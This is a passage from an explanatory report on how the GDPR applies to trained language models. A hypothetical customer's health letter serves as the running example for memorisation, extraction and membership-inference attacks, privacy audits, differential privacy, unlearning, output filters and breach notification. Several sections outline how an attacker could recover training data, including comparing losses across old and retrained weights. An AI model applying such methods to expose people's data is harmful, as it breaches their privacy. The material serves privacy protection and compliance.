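Domingo-Ferrer is probably right about the average person in a large training set. The usual reply is that an average can hide the few people who are badly exposed. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but these included practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. If Anna's company found that its model reproduced 0.1% of its letters, the figure would sound reassuring, but ten customers' letters could leak. Under the EDPB's standard, one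 such letter would be enough to prevent the model from counting as anonymous.

Domingo-Ferrer's criticism of planted test records has a similar problem. Researchers often add random strings to the training data and try to recover them later. He objects that such strings are unusual and therefore easy to detect, which makes the results too pessimistic. This objection holds for a typical customer's record, but the record of someone with a rare illness is also unusual. Kouam and colleagues found that planted routes could make some models look safer for real people than they were, and others more dangerous.

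### What is known about each form of access

Most of these experiments used models whose weights are public or models the researchers had trained themselves. There is much less evidence about commercial query services, because researchers usually need to know what was in the training data to confirm a leak, and the companies seldom disclose that. Researchers have extracted personal details from ChatGPT, which shows that keeping the weights private isn't enough to prevent leaks, but doesn't show how often they occur.

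Some of the attacks need only a model's answers, so they could in principle work against a query service too.

| Experiment | What the attacker needs from the model | Would a query service provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses from GPT-J (*On the Privacy of LLMs*) | Text answers | Yes, unless limits or filters interfere |
| Contact details from Pythia (Subramani and colleagues) | Text answers | Yes, but the attacker also needs the preceding text |
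| Passages from books (Cooper and colleagues) | Probability of each token | Only if it returns probabilities; otherwise the attacker must ask repeatedly |
| Membership in language models (Hayes and colleagues) | The model's loss on the whole text | Only if it returns enough probabilities |
| Movement predictions (Kouam and colleagues) | Predictions and their probabilities | Yes, if it returns probabilities |
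| Route generators (Bouras and colleagues) | The weights | No |
| Faces and other images (Wen and colleagues) | The weights for eight of ten attacks | For the other two |

If a model reproduces a passage once in 1,000 attempts, a user limited to 100 questions a day would need about ten days on average to see it, and might not recognise it. Someone with the weights can calculate the passage's probability directly, without generating any text, and can check thousands of passages in the same way. But if the model reproduces the passage in half of all attempts, a limit of 100 questions a day gives little protection.

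Cooper and colleagues tested models that continue a text, because their method is less suited to chatbots, which reply to the text instead. Their results therefore don't apply directly to a chat service, even one built on the same model.

Having a model's weights makes more attacks possible, but those attacks are not always more accurate. Among the studies here, only Wen and colleagues attacked the same models with and without the weights. The attacks that produced the most realistic faces all needed the weights, but one that needed only the model's outputs and a set of similar pictures scored better on some measures of closeness to the actual training photographs.

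If Anna's company offers its model as a query service that returns only text, the attacks that rely on probabilities become much harder, and a filter may catch some of the others. Publishing the weights would let anyone run all of these attacks. None of these experiments tested a model fine-tuned on a few thousand customer letters, so the company can't use them to estimate how likely its own model is to reveal Anna's illness. The closest evidence is research that Domingo-Ferrer cites, which found fine-tuned language models far more vulnerable to membership inference than models with only their initial training.

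## What a privacy test before release can show

A developer that has to show its model is anonymous can supply some of the evidence by running privacy attacks on the model. But the EDPB warns in Opinion 28/2024 that surviving known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The EDPB also asks for testing in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, but Brännvall and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain how to design a test or how far to trust the result.

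### Comparing a model with and without Anna's data

The EDPB describes the basic comparison in a footnote. In our example, the company would train one model on its full collection of letters, then train a second in the same way after removing everything about Anna, including any passage about her in her brother's letters. If someone can guess Anna's illness equally well from both models, the guess draws on what is true of people in general. If the guess works only with the first model, it relies on her data.

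Under the standard in a second footnote, the release should give a "significantly different 'posterior belief'". This means that what someone believes about Anna after using A(D) differs enough from what they would otherwise believe for an action to depend on the difference. The EDPB doesn't put a number on "significantly".

Comparing just two models isn't reliable, because training involves chance, so even two runs on the same letters produce different weights. A practical alternative is membership inference with reference models. The tester trains each reference model on a random half of the letters, so about half of the models are trained on any given letter. Suppose the models trained on Anna's letter have a loss of about 2.1 on it and the others about 3.0. If the company's model has a loss of 2.2 on it, the tester guesses that this model was also trained on her letter. The tester can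 use the same reference models to test every other letter.

This test carries out the EDPB's comparison for one fact, whether Anna's data was in D. Even if the attack fails, another attack might succeed, or someone might learn a different fact about her.

The company has to run the test before it deletes the letters, because it can't produce A(D′) without them. After the deletion, the EDPB would let it rely on a presumption instead. The company would have to show that someone could have reached the same conclusion about Anna from general knowledge, and others could rebut that.

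### A failed attack as a measurement

Brännvall and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, argue in a November 2026 paper that a failed attack is a measurement like any other. A laboratory that finds no lead in a water sample has to state the smallest amount its method could have detected. Similarly, a developer should state its test's detection limit (the smallest leakage the test reliably finds), bias (whether the test systematically overestimates or underestimates leakage) and uncertainty.

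In one worked example, the attack wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If the company tests 1,000 training letters with it, at least one flag is likely even if nothing leaks. Three or more flags would appear by chance 8% of the time, and four or more only 1.9% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the company therefore needs at least four flags to conclude that the model leaks.

The amount of leakage needed to reliably produce four flags depends on how good the attack is. If the attack catches every leaking letter, about seven in 1,000 must leak for the test to have a 95% chance of detecting the leakage. If it catches half of them, about 13 in 1,000 must leak, and if it catches one in ten, about 68. The company can't tell which figure applies until it has tried the attack on letters it knows leak.

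Testing more letters lowers the minimum share that must leak for the test to detect it, but not the minimum number. With all 10,000 of the company's letters, the same attack would need 16 flags to show significant leakage, and its detection limit would be about 13 letters even if it caught every leaking one. The company could honestly report that it found no significant leakage while a dozen customers were exposed. The EDPB, however, requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for each customer.

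Even a test without a single success leaves some risk. Suppose the company makes 300 independent attempts to get Anna's sentence out of the model, and all of them fail. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the $p$ for which 300 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01$$

The true success rate could be about 1%. Someone with a published copy of the weights can easily make 10,000 attempts, and at that rate about 100 would succeed. The upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so the company would need about 3,000 failed attempts with no successes to bring it down to one in 1,000. The result also covers only the prompts the company tried.

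By the same arithmetic, if the company tries to extract 300 randomly chosen letters and gets none, up to about 1% of its letters, or 100 of them, might still be extractable.

Bias in a privacy test can matter more than the number of attack attempts. In one study that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attack identified 4% of the training records overall, but it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. Another attack, on a fine-tuned language model, found 18.9% of the training records when the tester's reference model used data from the same source, and 4.9% when the data was only similar. A company that tests typical letters with a poorly matched reference model can get a reassuring result even if its model is unsafe.

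Brännvall and colleagues want developers to try a test where the leakage is known before relying on it. The company could plant 100 invented letters in the training data. If the attack finds ten of them, it misses about nine in ten letters of that kind, and the company should allow for that miss rate when it interprets the results for real letters. When it decides whether to release the model, it should compare its limit for acceptable leakage with the highest leakage rate consistent with the test result. In the case with 1,000 letters, a single flag is what chance would produce, but it is also consistent with up to 0.37% of the letters leaking.

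Other regulated fields already require tests to be validated. For example, EU rules on residues in food-producing animals accept a screening method only if it has been validated and wrongly passes at most 5% of the samples it should catch. Privacy testing has nothing comparable yet. Brännvall and colleagues know of no body that maintains reference cases or compares tests, and they didn't evaluate any test for their paper. Unlike food laboratories, privacy testers also have to deal with attacks that work on one model but may fail on another with different data or settings.

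### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits leakage through the training method, so the limit doesn't depend on a tester finding the right attack. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one protected unit, such as one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

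$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

M is what the EDPB calls A. S could be all the models that complete Anna's sentence with the name of her illness. The inequality limits how much including her data in the training set can raise the probability of such a model, and it must also hold with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, sets the limit, and a smaller ε gives more protection. The number δ (delta) is the probability with which the limit may fail, possibly completely, so developers set it very low.

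A survey method from 1965 is a simple example. A person asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Her answer is true three times out of four, so a "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. Here $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

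For a model, suppose that somebody initially thinks there is a probability $p$ that Anna's data was in the training set. If δ is 0, then whatever they do with the model, their belief afterwards can't exceed

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}p}{e^{\varepsilon}p + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 1% and ε is 1, the ceiling is 0.0272 divided by 1.0172, or about 2.7%. At ε = 8, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981 and the ceiling rises to about 97%.

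| ε | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack's performance may be far below them. But they do rule out some attacks. The data broker's hypothetical attack flagged 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members, so it was 50 times as likely to flag a member as a non-member. An attack with that ratio is impossible against a model with an ε below about 3.9, because $e^{3.9}$ is roughly 50.

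A large ε protects long passages much better than it hides whether a document was in the training data. Suppose a model trained without Anna's letter had a one in 10 quadrillion chance of producing a particular 50-token passage from it. At ε = 8, including her letter can raise that chance to at most about 3 in 10 trillion, plus δ. A short secret is easier to expose. If the model trained without her letter would output the right illness once in 10,000 attempts, including the letter at ε = 8 can raise that rate to at most about 30%.

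The guarantee holds whatever people later do with the model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it has to account for every release from the same data. If the company trains two models on the letters, each with an ε of 2, their combined ε could be as high as 4. The guarantee also depends on correct programming. An audit can check this by planting records in the training data and calculating the smallest ε that would explain how easily an attacker finds them. If that ε is higher than the promised one, there is a mistake somewhere.

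### The cost in accuracy

The noise that hides Anna's illness also hides rare details that a model might need. Cyffers reports that the best ordinary models get about 90% on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, while one trained entirely with differential privacy at ε = 8 gets 39.2%.

The best-known language model trained entirely with differential privacy is VaultGemma, which Google released with open weights in September 2025. It has one billion weights, and its training had an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 10 billion. The technical report, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues' *VaultGemma* (2025), compares the model with a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

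| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google describes the gap as about five years of progress. Some of it may come from the older Gemma 2 methods that Google used to build VaultGemma.

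Differential privacy can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that hadn't existed when its original training data was collected. They then had the model write articles on the same subjects and used software to check the individual claims. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims were correct. With differential privacy, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, the latter no better than the 32.9% before fine-tuning. The model tended to make up facts that it had failed to learn.

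Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact has to appear several times before a model trained this way learns it. This helps Anna's company because the model can learn how to apologise for a late parcel, which thousands of letters do, without learning her diagnosis, which appears in only one. But the model might also invent the terms of a warranty that appears in only a few replies.

### A text passage or a whole person

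An ε means little unless the reader knows what unit it protects. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's training program splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones into a single sequence. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues add that if the same sequence appears twice, each copy counts as a separate unit.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the blog post *VaultGemma* that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences mention. They accept that protecting each user would be better where a developer can tell which data belongs to which user.

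Anna's company knows who wrote each letter, so it can group the letters by author. If it instead protects each letter separately with an ε of 2 and Anna wrote six, the limits add up to 12 for her. A belief that starts at 1% could then rise to 99.9%. The EDPB's comparison removes everything about Anna, so a guarantee for each letter covers less than the comparison requires.

The problem extends beyond VaultGemma. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a method that protects a single prompt, and warns that a person's protection weakens with each additional prompt they contribute. Even a guarantee for each customer would not cover what Anna's brother wrote about her. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing artificial data, notes that protecting each user may not protect a secret that other people repeat.

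Two tests of VaultGemma show how much the result depends on which passages are tested. Google gave the model the beginnings of about a million passages, sampled evenly from its training sources, and detected no memorisation. Statistically, this suggests that the model has memorised at most about three in a million such passages. But most of the sampled passages probably occurred only once in the training data. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's share rose to 9.8%.

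Diwan and colleagues couldn't check whether the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, because Google hasn't published it. Still, one completion was the second half of a long, random-looking code, which luck can't plausibly explain. The results are consistent with Google's guarantee, which doesn't cover repeated text, but they make "no detectable memorization" a misleading description of the model as a whole.

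A model doesn't always reproduce text that was repeated in its training data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between one and 50 times. They then prompted four fine-tuned models with the text that came before each one. Two models reproduced at least half of the details that appeared ten times, and a third model reproduced at least half of those that appeared 50 times. When the four models were fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 5, none reproduced any of the details, even those that appeared 50 times.

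This is encouraging for a company that fine-tunes a small model. But the guarantee doesn't ensure this result, because it applies to one training example, and adding up the limits for 50 examples gives an ε of 250. Only 80 of the planted details appeared 50 times. By the same arithmetic as before, no successes among 80 is consistent with a success rate of up to about 3.7% in any one model. Noor and colleagues also found that membership scores didn't reliably show which details an attacker could extract, so a company can't rely on them to identify the letters that need removing.

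### Whether any authority has set an acceptable ε

Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set values for ε, and the EDPB's draft guidelines don't mention differential privacy. The UK's regulator, the ICO, comes closest to addressing the question. Its *Differential privacy*, which is under review, accepts that the method can produce anonymous information if the developer adds enough noise, but recommends tuning the noise case by case.

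Other public bodies offer rough guidance on ε. According to Brännvall and colleagues, NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection and that values below 1 are considered reasonable. It adds that many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and that values near the top of that range don't always protect people meaningfully. GovTech Singapore's *Introduction & Core Concepts* recommends staying below 1 for conservative protection but acknowledges that there is no consensus.

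The ε of released models varies widely. The blog Ted is writing things lists values from 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language, for the Google models that suggest the next word on Android phones. Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, advertises that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance". VaultGemma's ε of 2 per sequence might be useful evidence under the GDPR, but no authority has declared it sufficient.

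Without an official value for ε, a company could first decide how confident an attacker may become and calculate ε from that, as Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) propose in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*. If the company decides that an attacker's confidence in a guess may never rise from 1% to above 5%, it needs an ε of about 1.65. The calculation doesn't settle whether 5% is acceptable, but a regulator or a customer can discuss that limit more easily than a value of ε.

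Critics think differential privacy rarely provides both useful accuracy and a meaningful guarantee in practice. Brännvall and colleagues cite work by Domingo-Ferrer and others that finds acceptable accuracy in machine learning mostly at values of ε, the privacy budget, too large for the guarantee to mean much. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that vulnerability grows exponentially with ε, so a large budget no longer supports the usual claims about privacy. Cyffers replies that the difficulty is in judging privacy risk, which is necessary with any method, and that abandoning differential privacy for this reason leads companies to choose less safe methods.

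A large ε isn't good evidence of anonymity, though Cyffers is right that an output filter or a failed attack isn't more trustworthy just because it comes without an ε. At ε = 8, the company would still need a test to find out whether a stranger could tell that Anna was in the data.

### Evidence for a query service and for published weights

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish formal evidence (a mathematical guarantee), empirical evidence (the results of attacks) and indirect evidence (such as documentation of how the developer built the model).

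| Evidence | What it establishes | For a query service | For published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | An upper limit on leakage under any attack | Useful, but may cost more accuracy than necessary | Best suited, if ε is small and the unit is a person |
| Empirical | What particular attacks achieve | Well suited, if the provider repeats the tests | Necessary for most models, but can't cover future attacks |
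| Indirect | Signs of higher or lower risk | A way to decide how much testing to do | Enough only for very simple models, if at all |

Indirect evidence that a model protects privacy is easy to collect. Findata, the Finnish authority for the reuse of health data, gives people who want to take a model out of its secure environment a form with 28 questions, one of which asks whether they have tested the model's resistance to attacks. Such evidence may be enough for a hospital's formula with five coefficients, but not for a model with a billion weights, which can leak personal data even without overfitting.

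A company that offers its model as a query service can test it through the same interface that users will have. The test should return the same kind of answers users receive, but use more queries than one account permits. The company can repeat the test whenever someone publishes a better attack.

A company cannot recall published weights, so it has only one chance to prevent leakage. Even a test with a safety margin may not cover a better method of attack. The guarantee from differential privacy does, which makes it the natural evidence for such a release. Testing complements the guarantee, because the guarantee puts an upper limit on leakage and a successful attack shows a minimum.

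If Anna's company wants to publish its model, it should apply differential privacy to each customer rather than each letter, choose a small ε, and run privacy attacks on the trained model while the company still has the letters. If the model's drafts are unusable at any ε small enough to protect her, the company would do better to keep the weights and offer a query service, because a clean test result can't replace the guarantee that a small ε gives.

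## What the law can do for a person after a model is released

Suppose Anna agrees to let a company train a model on what she wrote about her health, and the company then releases the model. A year later, her neighbour types in the name of Anna's town and a few words about a late parcel, and the model completes the sentence with the name of Anna's illness. Anna wants the company to remove the sentence and stop other people from finding it. The company's options depend on whether it runs the model as a query service or has published the weights.

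### Finding Anna in the model

Before the company can correct or erase anything, it has to find out what the model retains about her. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that doesn't need to identify people for its own purposes doesn't have to keep extra information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it can't identify the person making a request, her rights of access, rectification and erasure don't apply unless she supplies information that makes identification possible. Article 12(2) lets it refuse an objection on the same ground.

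Anna can supply that information, because her neighbour can show her what he typed. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) recommends that developers of generative models prepare a set of prompts for such requests, and allows developers to ask people for prompts that reveal their data. If the company still has Anna's letter, it can check the letter first and then test whether the model reproduces it.

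According to CNIL, however, the developer that scraped Anna's cycling forum post doesn't have to keep identifying details, or the training data itself, just so people can exercise their rights. It may ask her for the page's address and her nickname. Anna would then have to tell a company she has never dealt with which nickname is hers, and probably what illness to test for. The company may use these details only to handle her request.

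A developer that has deleted its training data may never be able to tell whether its model memorised a particular person's data. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that receives an erasure request from one person after a privacy test found no significant leakage across its records. The test gives little evidence about that person's data, and the company can't run a better one without the original data. CNIL recommends telling people in this position that the model may have memorised their data. That is honest, but it doesn't identify anything specific that the person could have erased.

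She may also be asking the wrong company. Some chatbots search the web or a separate database before they answer, so the forum post may have come from one of those sources rather than the model's weights. In that case, retraining the model wouldn't help.

All of this assumes that her rights apply to the model itself, but the Hamburg Commissioner would limit them to a system's input and output. Germany's federal commissioner asked in its 2025 consultation how people could exercise their rights over models at all, according to Roccia of the privacy association IAPP.

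### Rectification and the complaints about false statements

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. It is of little use to Anna because the sentence is true. It matters more to people when a chatbot produces false information about them, and noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over such errors.

Max Schrems, noyb's founder, was the complainant in the earlier case, from April 2024. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him. According to the complaint, as reported by Fortune (2024), OpenAI told him it could not stop this and did not disclose where the false date came from. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, records that Austria's authority tried conciliation and then decided that the case was not its responsibility alone. A complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission had the case by January 2025, and the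 log still listed it as pending in December 2025.

The later complaint concerns a much more damaging falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and sentenced to 21 years in prison, though none of this had happened (Fortune, 2025). noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf in March 2025, relying on the principle in Article 5(1)(d) that personal data must be accurate. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing false results about him. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead on the case, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing.

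In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Meyerdierks and Jansen think that an invented statement about an identifiable person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. By that test, the answer Holmen received should count as personal data, because he had asked a plain question and the reply mixed the invention with details resembling his real life. A murder in a story that a user had asked the chatbot to make up might not count.

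They also point out that such statements don't reproduce errors in the training data. This limits rectification. Someone can correct a wrong birthday in a database, but there may be no false record of a murder anywhere for OpenAI to correct or delete. OpenAI would have to change how the model responds to questions about Holmen, or block certain answers. A company running a query service can do either for all its users, but once it has published the weights, it can only offer a corrected version.

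### Erasure and objection

Erasure under Article 17 suits Anna better, and she has several possible grounds for it. She can withdraw her consent to the use of her health information, which obliges the company to erase it if no other legal basis applies. The withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. The company used the rest of her letter on the basis of legitimate interest, so she can object to that use under Article 21 on grounds relating to her particular situation. The company must then stop using it unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. Veale and colleagues consider compelling grounds a high bar that a purely commercial interest is unlikely to meet. A successful objection is also a ground for erasure.

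CNIL would weigh the sensitivity of the data and the harm from disclosure against the cost and feasibility of removal. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase their data from a large language model trained on public sources. Retraining would be very expensive, and the developer may in principle refuse. In another, an insurer's model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim. The provider must in principle propose a solution, even though the person never objected to the training.

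Anna's case is closer to the insurance example. It concerns health data that was never public, and the company would only have to repeat its fine-tuning, not build a language model from scratch.

CNIL's argument for considering cost is also weaker for data used with consent. It treats erasure as following largely from the right to object, which involves weighing interests. But withdrawing consent involves no such weighing, and Article 17 mentions the cost of implementation only in its rule on informing other organisations. A company could reply that the law can't require the impossible, but that reply would be stronger from a developer that could not remove the data than from one that found it expensive. CNIL accepts that people can agree to training after a clear warning that later erasure from the model won't be possible. The email to Anna instead said that she could ask the company to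 erase her data.

CNIL allows the company to collect several requests and retrain periodically, using output filters in the meantime if it can't retrain before the response deadline. While the company considers Anna's objection, she can also demand under Article 18 that it restrict its use of her data. The company could set her letter aside in an archive but not in a trained model, so a strict reading would require it to suspend the whole service. A filter is the likelier compromise.

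### Telling the people who have copies

If the company published the weights, deleting the letter from its own model doesn't remove it from copies that others have already downloaded. Article 19 requires a controller to tell each recipient about a correction, erasure or restriction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to tell Anna who the recipients are if she asks. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has to erase data it made public must also take reasonable steps, considering the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that Anna has asked them to erase any copies.

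This can work well when the recipient is a named partner with a contract. The company sends the partner a new version, and the contract can require the partner to install it and delete the old one. CNIL recommends such clauses for models, and suggests logging downloads of shared datasets so that the provider knows whom to notify. A company could also log downloads of its model weights.

An open-weight release is much harder to deal with. People may have downloaded the file from other sites, or fine-tuned it and published the result under a new name. The company can put a notice on its download page and write to the organisations it knows about, but neither provision requires it to make them delete anything. A firm in the EU that receives the notice has its own duties if the weights are personal data for it, but someone who keeps a copy at home for purely personal use may have none. The notice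 also has to be discreet. If it states that the company has removed a sentence about an illness from a customer in Anna's town, curious readers will know what to look for in the old version.

### Removing a letter from the weights

Unlearning is exact if the resulting model is one that the company could have obtained by training without Anna's data from the start. The simplest method is to retrain without her data. The company would go back to the original language model and fine-tune it on the remaining letters, after also removing passages about her from her brother's letters. A developer that trained a large model from scratch on scraped text might have to repeat months of work to remove the influence of one forum post.

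A developer can reduce the cost by preparing for deletions in advance. It splits 10,000 letters into ten groups, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. When Anna asks for erasure, it retrains only the model that used her letter, at about a tenth of the cost. But each model learns from fewer examples, which can make the drafts worse, and the saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If ten customers ask in the same month and their letters are spread at random, the expected share of models that need retraining is

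$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Approximate unlearning alters the finished model. One method reverses the usual training step, changing the weights to raise the loss on Anna's sentence. Another trains the model to give a bland continuation instead. A third uses influence functions to estimate how much each record contributed to the weights, so that the developer can try to undo that contribution. These methods can take far less computation than retraining, but the model's drafts get worse if the correction is too strong, and the sentence remains recoverable if it is too weak.

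A company can't easily tell whether approximate unlearning has worked. The ideal check is to compare the altered model with one retrained without Anna's data, but a company that had the retrained model wouldn't need the altered one. Without it, the company has to try to extract her data from the altered model, and a failed attempt may only mean that it didn't find the right prompt. Text that seems to be gone can also return when someone trains the model further on related material or stores the weights at lower precision, and people routinely do both with open weights.

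Regulators' most recent assessments of unlearning are cautious. In January 2026, CNIL wrote that the field frequently produces promising advances, but that retraining is the most effective technique and the available solutions are not always satisfactory. In its July draft on scraping, the EDPB listed unlearning among the measures to consider in the longer term, and wrote that algorithms might replace filters or retraining if they could one day guarantee the deletion of specific data. Only exact retraining can therefore support a confident answer to Anna, and only for the new version.

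Deletion can also create risks, including for other people, because of the privacy onion effect. If Anna's letter was one of two about rare illnesses, deleting it may make the other stand out more.

For Anna, the more immediate risk is that both versions of the model are in circulation. Suppose the loss on her letter is 2.2 under the old model and 3.0 under the retrained one, while the loss on most other letters barely changes. Anyone with her letter and both sets of weights can see that the company probably removed it. Her neighbour, who doesn't have the letter, could write 100 versions of the sentence, each naming a different illness, and look for the one whose loss differs most between the two models. Her erasure request would then have helped him identify her illness. He would be using the same comparison that the EDPB recommends for testing whether a conclusion relies on a person's data.

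A query service can largely avoid this by switching off the old version, although answers already saved from it remain. If the weights are public, the company could combine many deletions in one update, so that each one stands out less. Anna would still be better off if fewer people had the old version.

### Output filters

Because a company can add an output filter quickly, the EDPB wants developers who discover sensitive data in a model's output to strengthen filters or restrict certain prompts immediately. CNIL accepts filters as a response to requests for rectification, erasure or objection if retraining would be disproportionate, but the developer must show that the filters are effective and that users can't bypass them.

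When people object to the use of their data, CNIL prefers that a company filter answers by general rules rather than keep a list of those people and block answers about them. For example, software can detect names and replace them in any answer that doesn't need them. A list of people who have objected is itself sensitive, so the company has to secure it. Blocking the listed names can also make membership inference easier. If the service drafts a reply for every name except Anna's, a stranger can infer that she asked the company to block hers.

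General rules work less well for the sentence about her, because the company removed names before training and the neighbour recognises her from her town and parcel. A filter that blocked any combination of a place and an illness would protect her, but it might also stop the model from drafting sensible replies to customers who mention their health.

| Method | Effect on the weights | Effect for a query service | Effect on copies already made |
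|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without Anna's data | New weights that her data never influenced | All users get the new model | None, unless holders switch to the new version |
| Approximate unlearning | Altered weights that may still hold traces | All users get the altered model | None, unless holders switch to the new version |
| Output filter | None | Blocks the answers it recognises | None, unless the holder runs the filter |

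If the company publishes the new version's weights, Anna, or an organisation acting for her, can download them and calculate the probability the model assigns to her sentence. With a query service that returns only text, she mostly has to rely on what the company tells her.

### Whether the leak is a personal data breach

Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a "breach of security" that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. If the leak meets that definition, Article 33 requires the company to notify its supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The amendment under negotiation would limit this duty to breaches likely to put people at high risk, which is already the threshold in Article 34 for informing those affected.

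Security has plainly failed if someone breaks into a query service and copies the weights, but it is less clear whether it has failed when the company published the weights itself and the neighbour used them as anyone might.

The argument against calling this a breach is that nobody overcame a security measure. The company chose to publish the weights, and the neighbour did only what he was allowed to do. If the weights contained information about Anna's illness, the company disclosed health data without a legal basis, and the remedy is to enforce the rules on lawful processing. A firm that deliberately printed a customer's letter in an advertisement would be in serious trouble, but few people would call it a security incident. Brännvall and colleagues also distinguish a model's leakage, which exists whether or not anyone exploits it, from a data leak that counts as a breach. Without this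 distinction, a company could face a breach on the day it released a vulnerable model, before anyone had used it.

If a company publishes a model for drafting letters and the model reveals someone's diagnosis, the argument for calling this a breach starts from the word "accidental" in the GDPR's definition. The company meant to publish the model but disclosed the diagnosis by mistake. Similarly, an employee who mistakenly attaches the customer database to a newsletter means to send the email, and that is an ordinary example of a breach. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* tells a provider whose model turns out to reveal personal data to consider whether a breach has occurred, and if so to document it and give any notice required. This applies even if the provider had honestly judged the model anonymous. In 2018, Veale and colleagues reached a similar conclusion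 about models that a company passes on without a legal basis.

The argument from accident is stronger for a company that believed its model was anonymous, since it meant to keep the letters confidential and failed. The argument applies poorly to a company that knew what the weights contained and published them anyway, so the more reckless company may escape the duty to notify. It would still face the higher fines for unlawful processing, but Anna might not hear about the leak. A regulator could avoid this by counting any release that undermines the confidentiality required by Article 32 as a breach of security, whatever the company knew.

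According to CNIL, a breach doesn't necessarily mean the provider was at fault. A provider may not be liable if it carried out and documented a sufficient analysis, an unforeseeable new technique later made extraction possible, and it responded properly. Notification is therefore less risky for a careful company.

The form of release also affects what the company can report. CNIL wants providers to find out, where possible, whether anyone has exploited the vulnerability and who. A query service may have logs showing 40 prompts about Anna's town. A company that published the weights has no such logs, so it has to assess the risk without knowing how many people have seen the sentence. Under Article 34, a company also does not have to inform people if it has since taken measures that make a high risk unlikely. Shutting down or retraining a query service could meet that exception, but taking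 down a download page would not, because the old copies still work. If the company's tests recovered three customers' letters, it should be able to write to all three, and it might have to rely on a public notice to reach anyone else who could be affected.

### Models trained unlawfully, and the firms that use them

Suppose a company trains a model on health data, and an authority finds that the company's request for consent was misleading, so it had no legal basis for the training. Under EDPB Opinion 28/2024, the authority can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing or order the company to erase the data it used unlawfully. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that this is proportionate. The authority can act without a request from the person whose data was used. It should consider the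 risks to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data and whether a remedy is feasible. The company can therefore argue for retraining the model instead of deleting it, which is a reasonable offer for a fine-tuned model.

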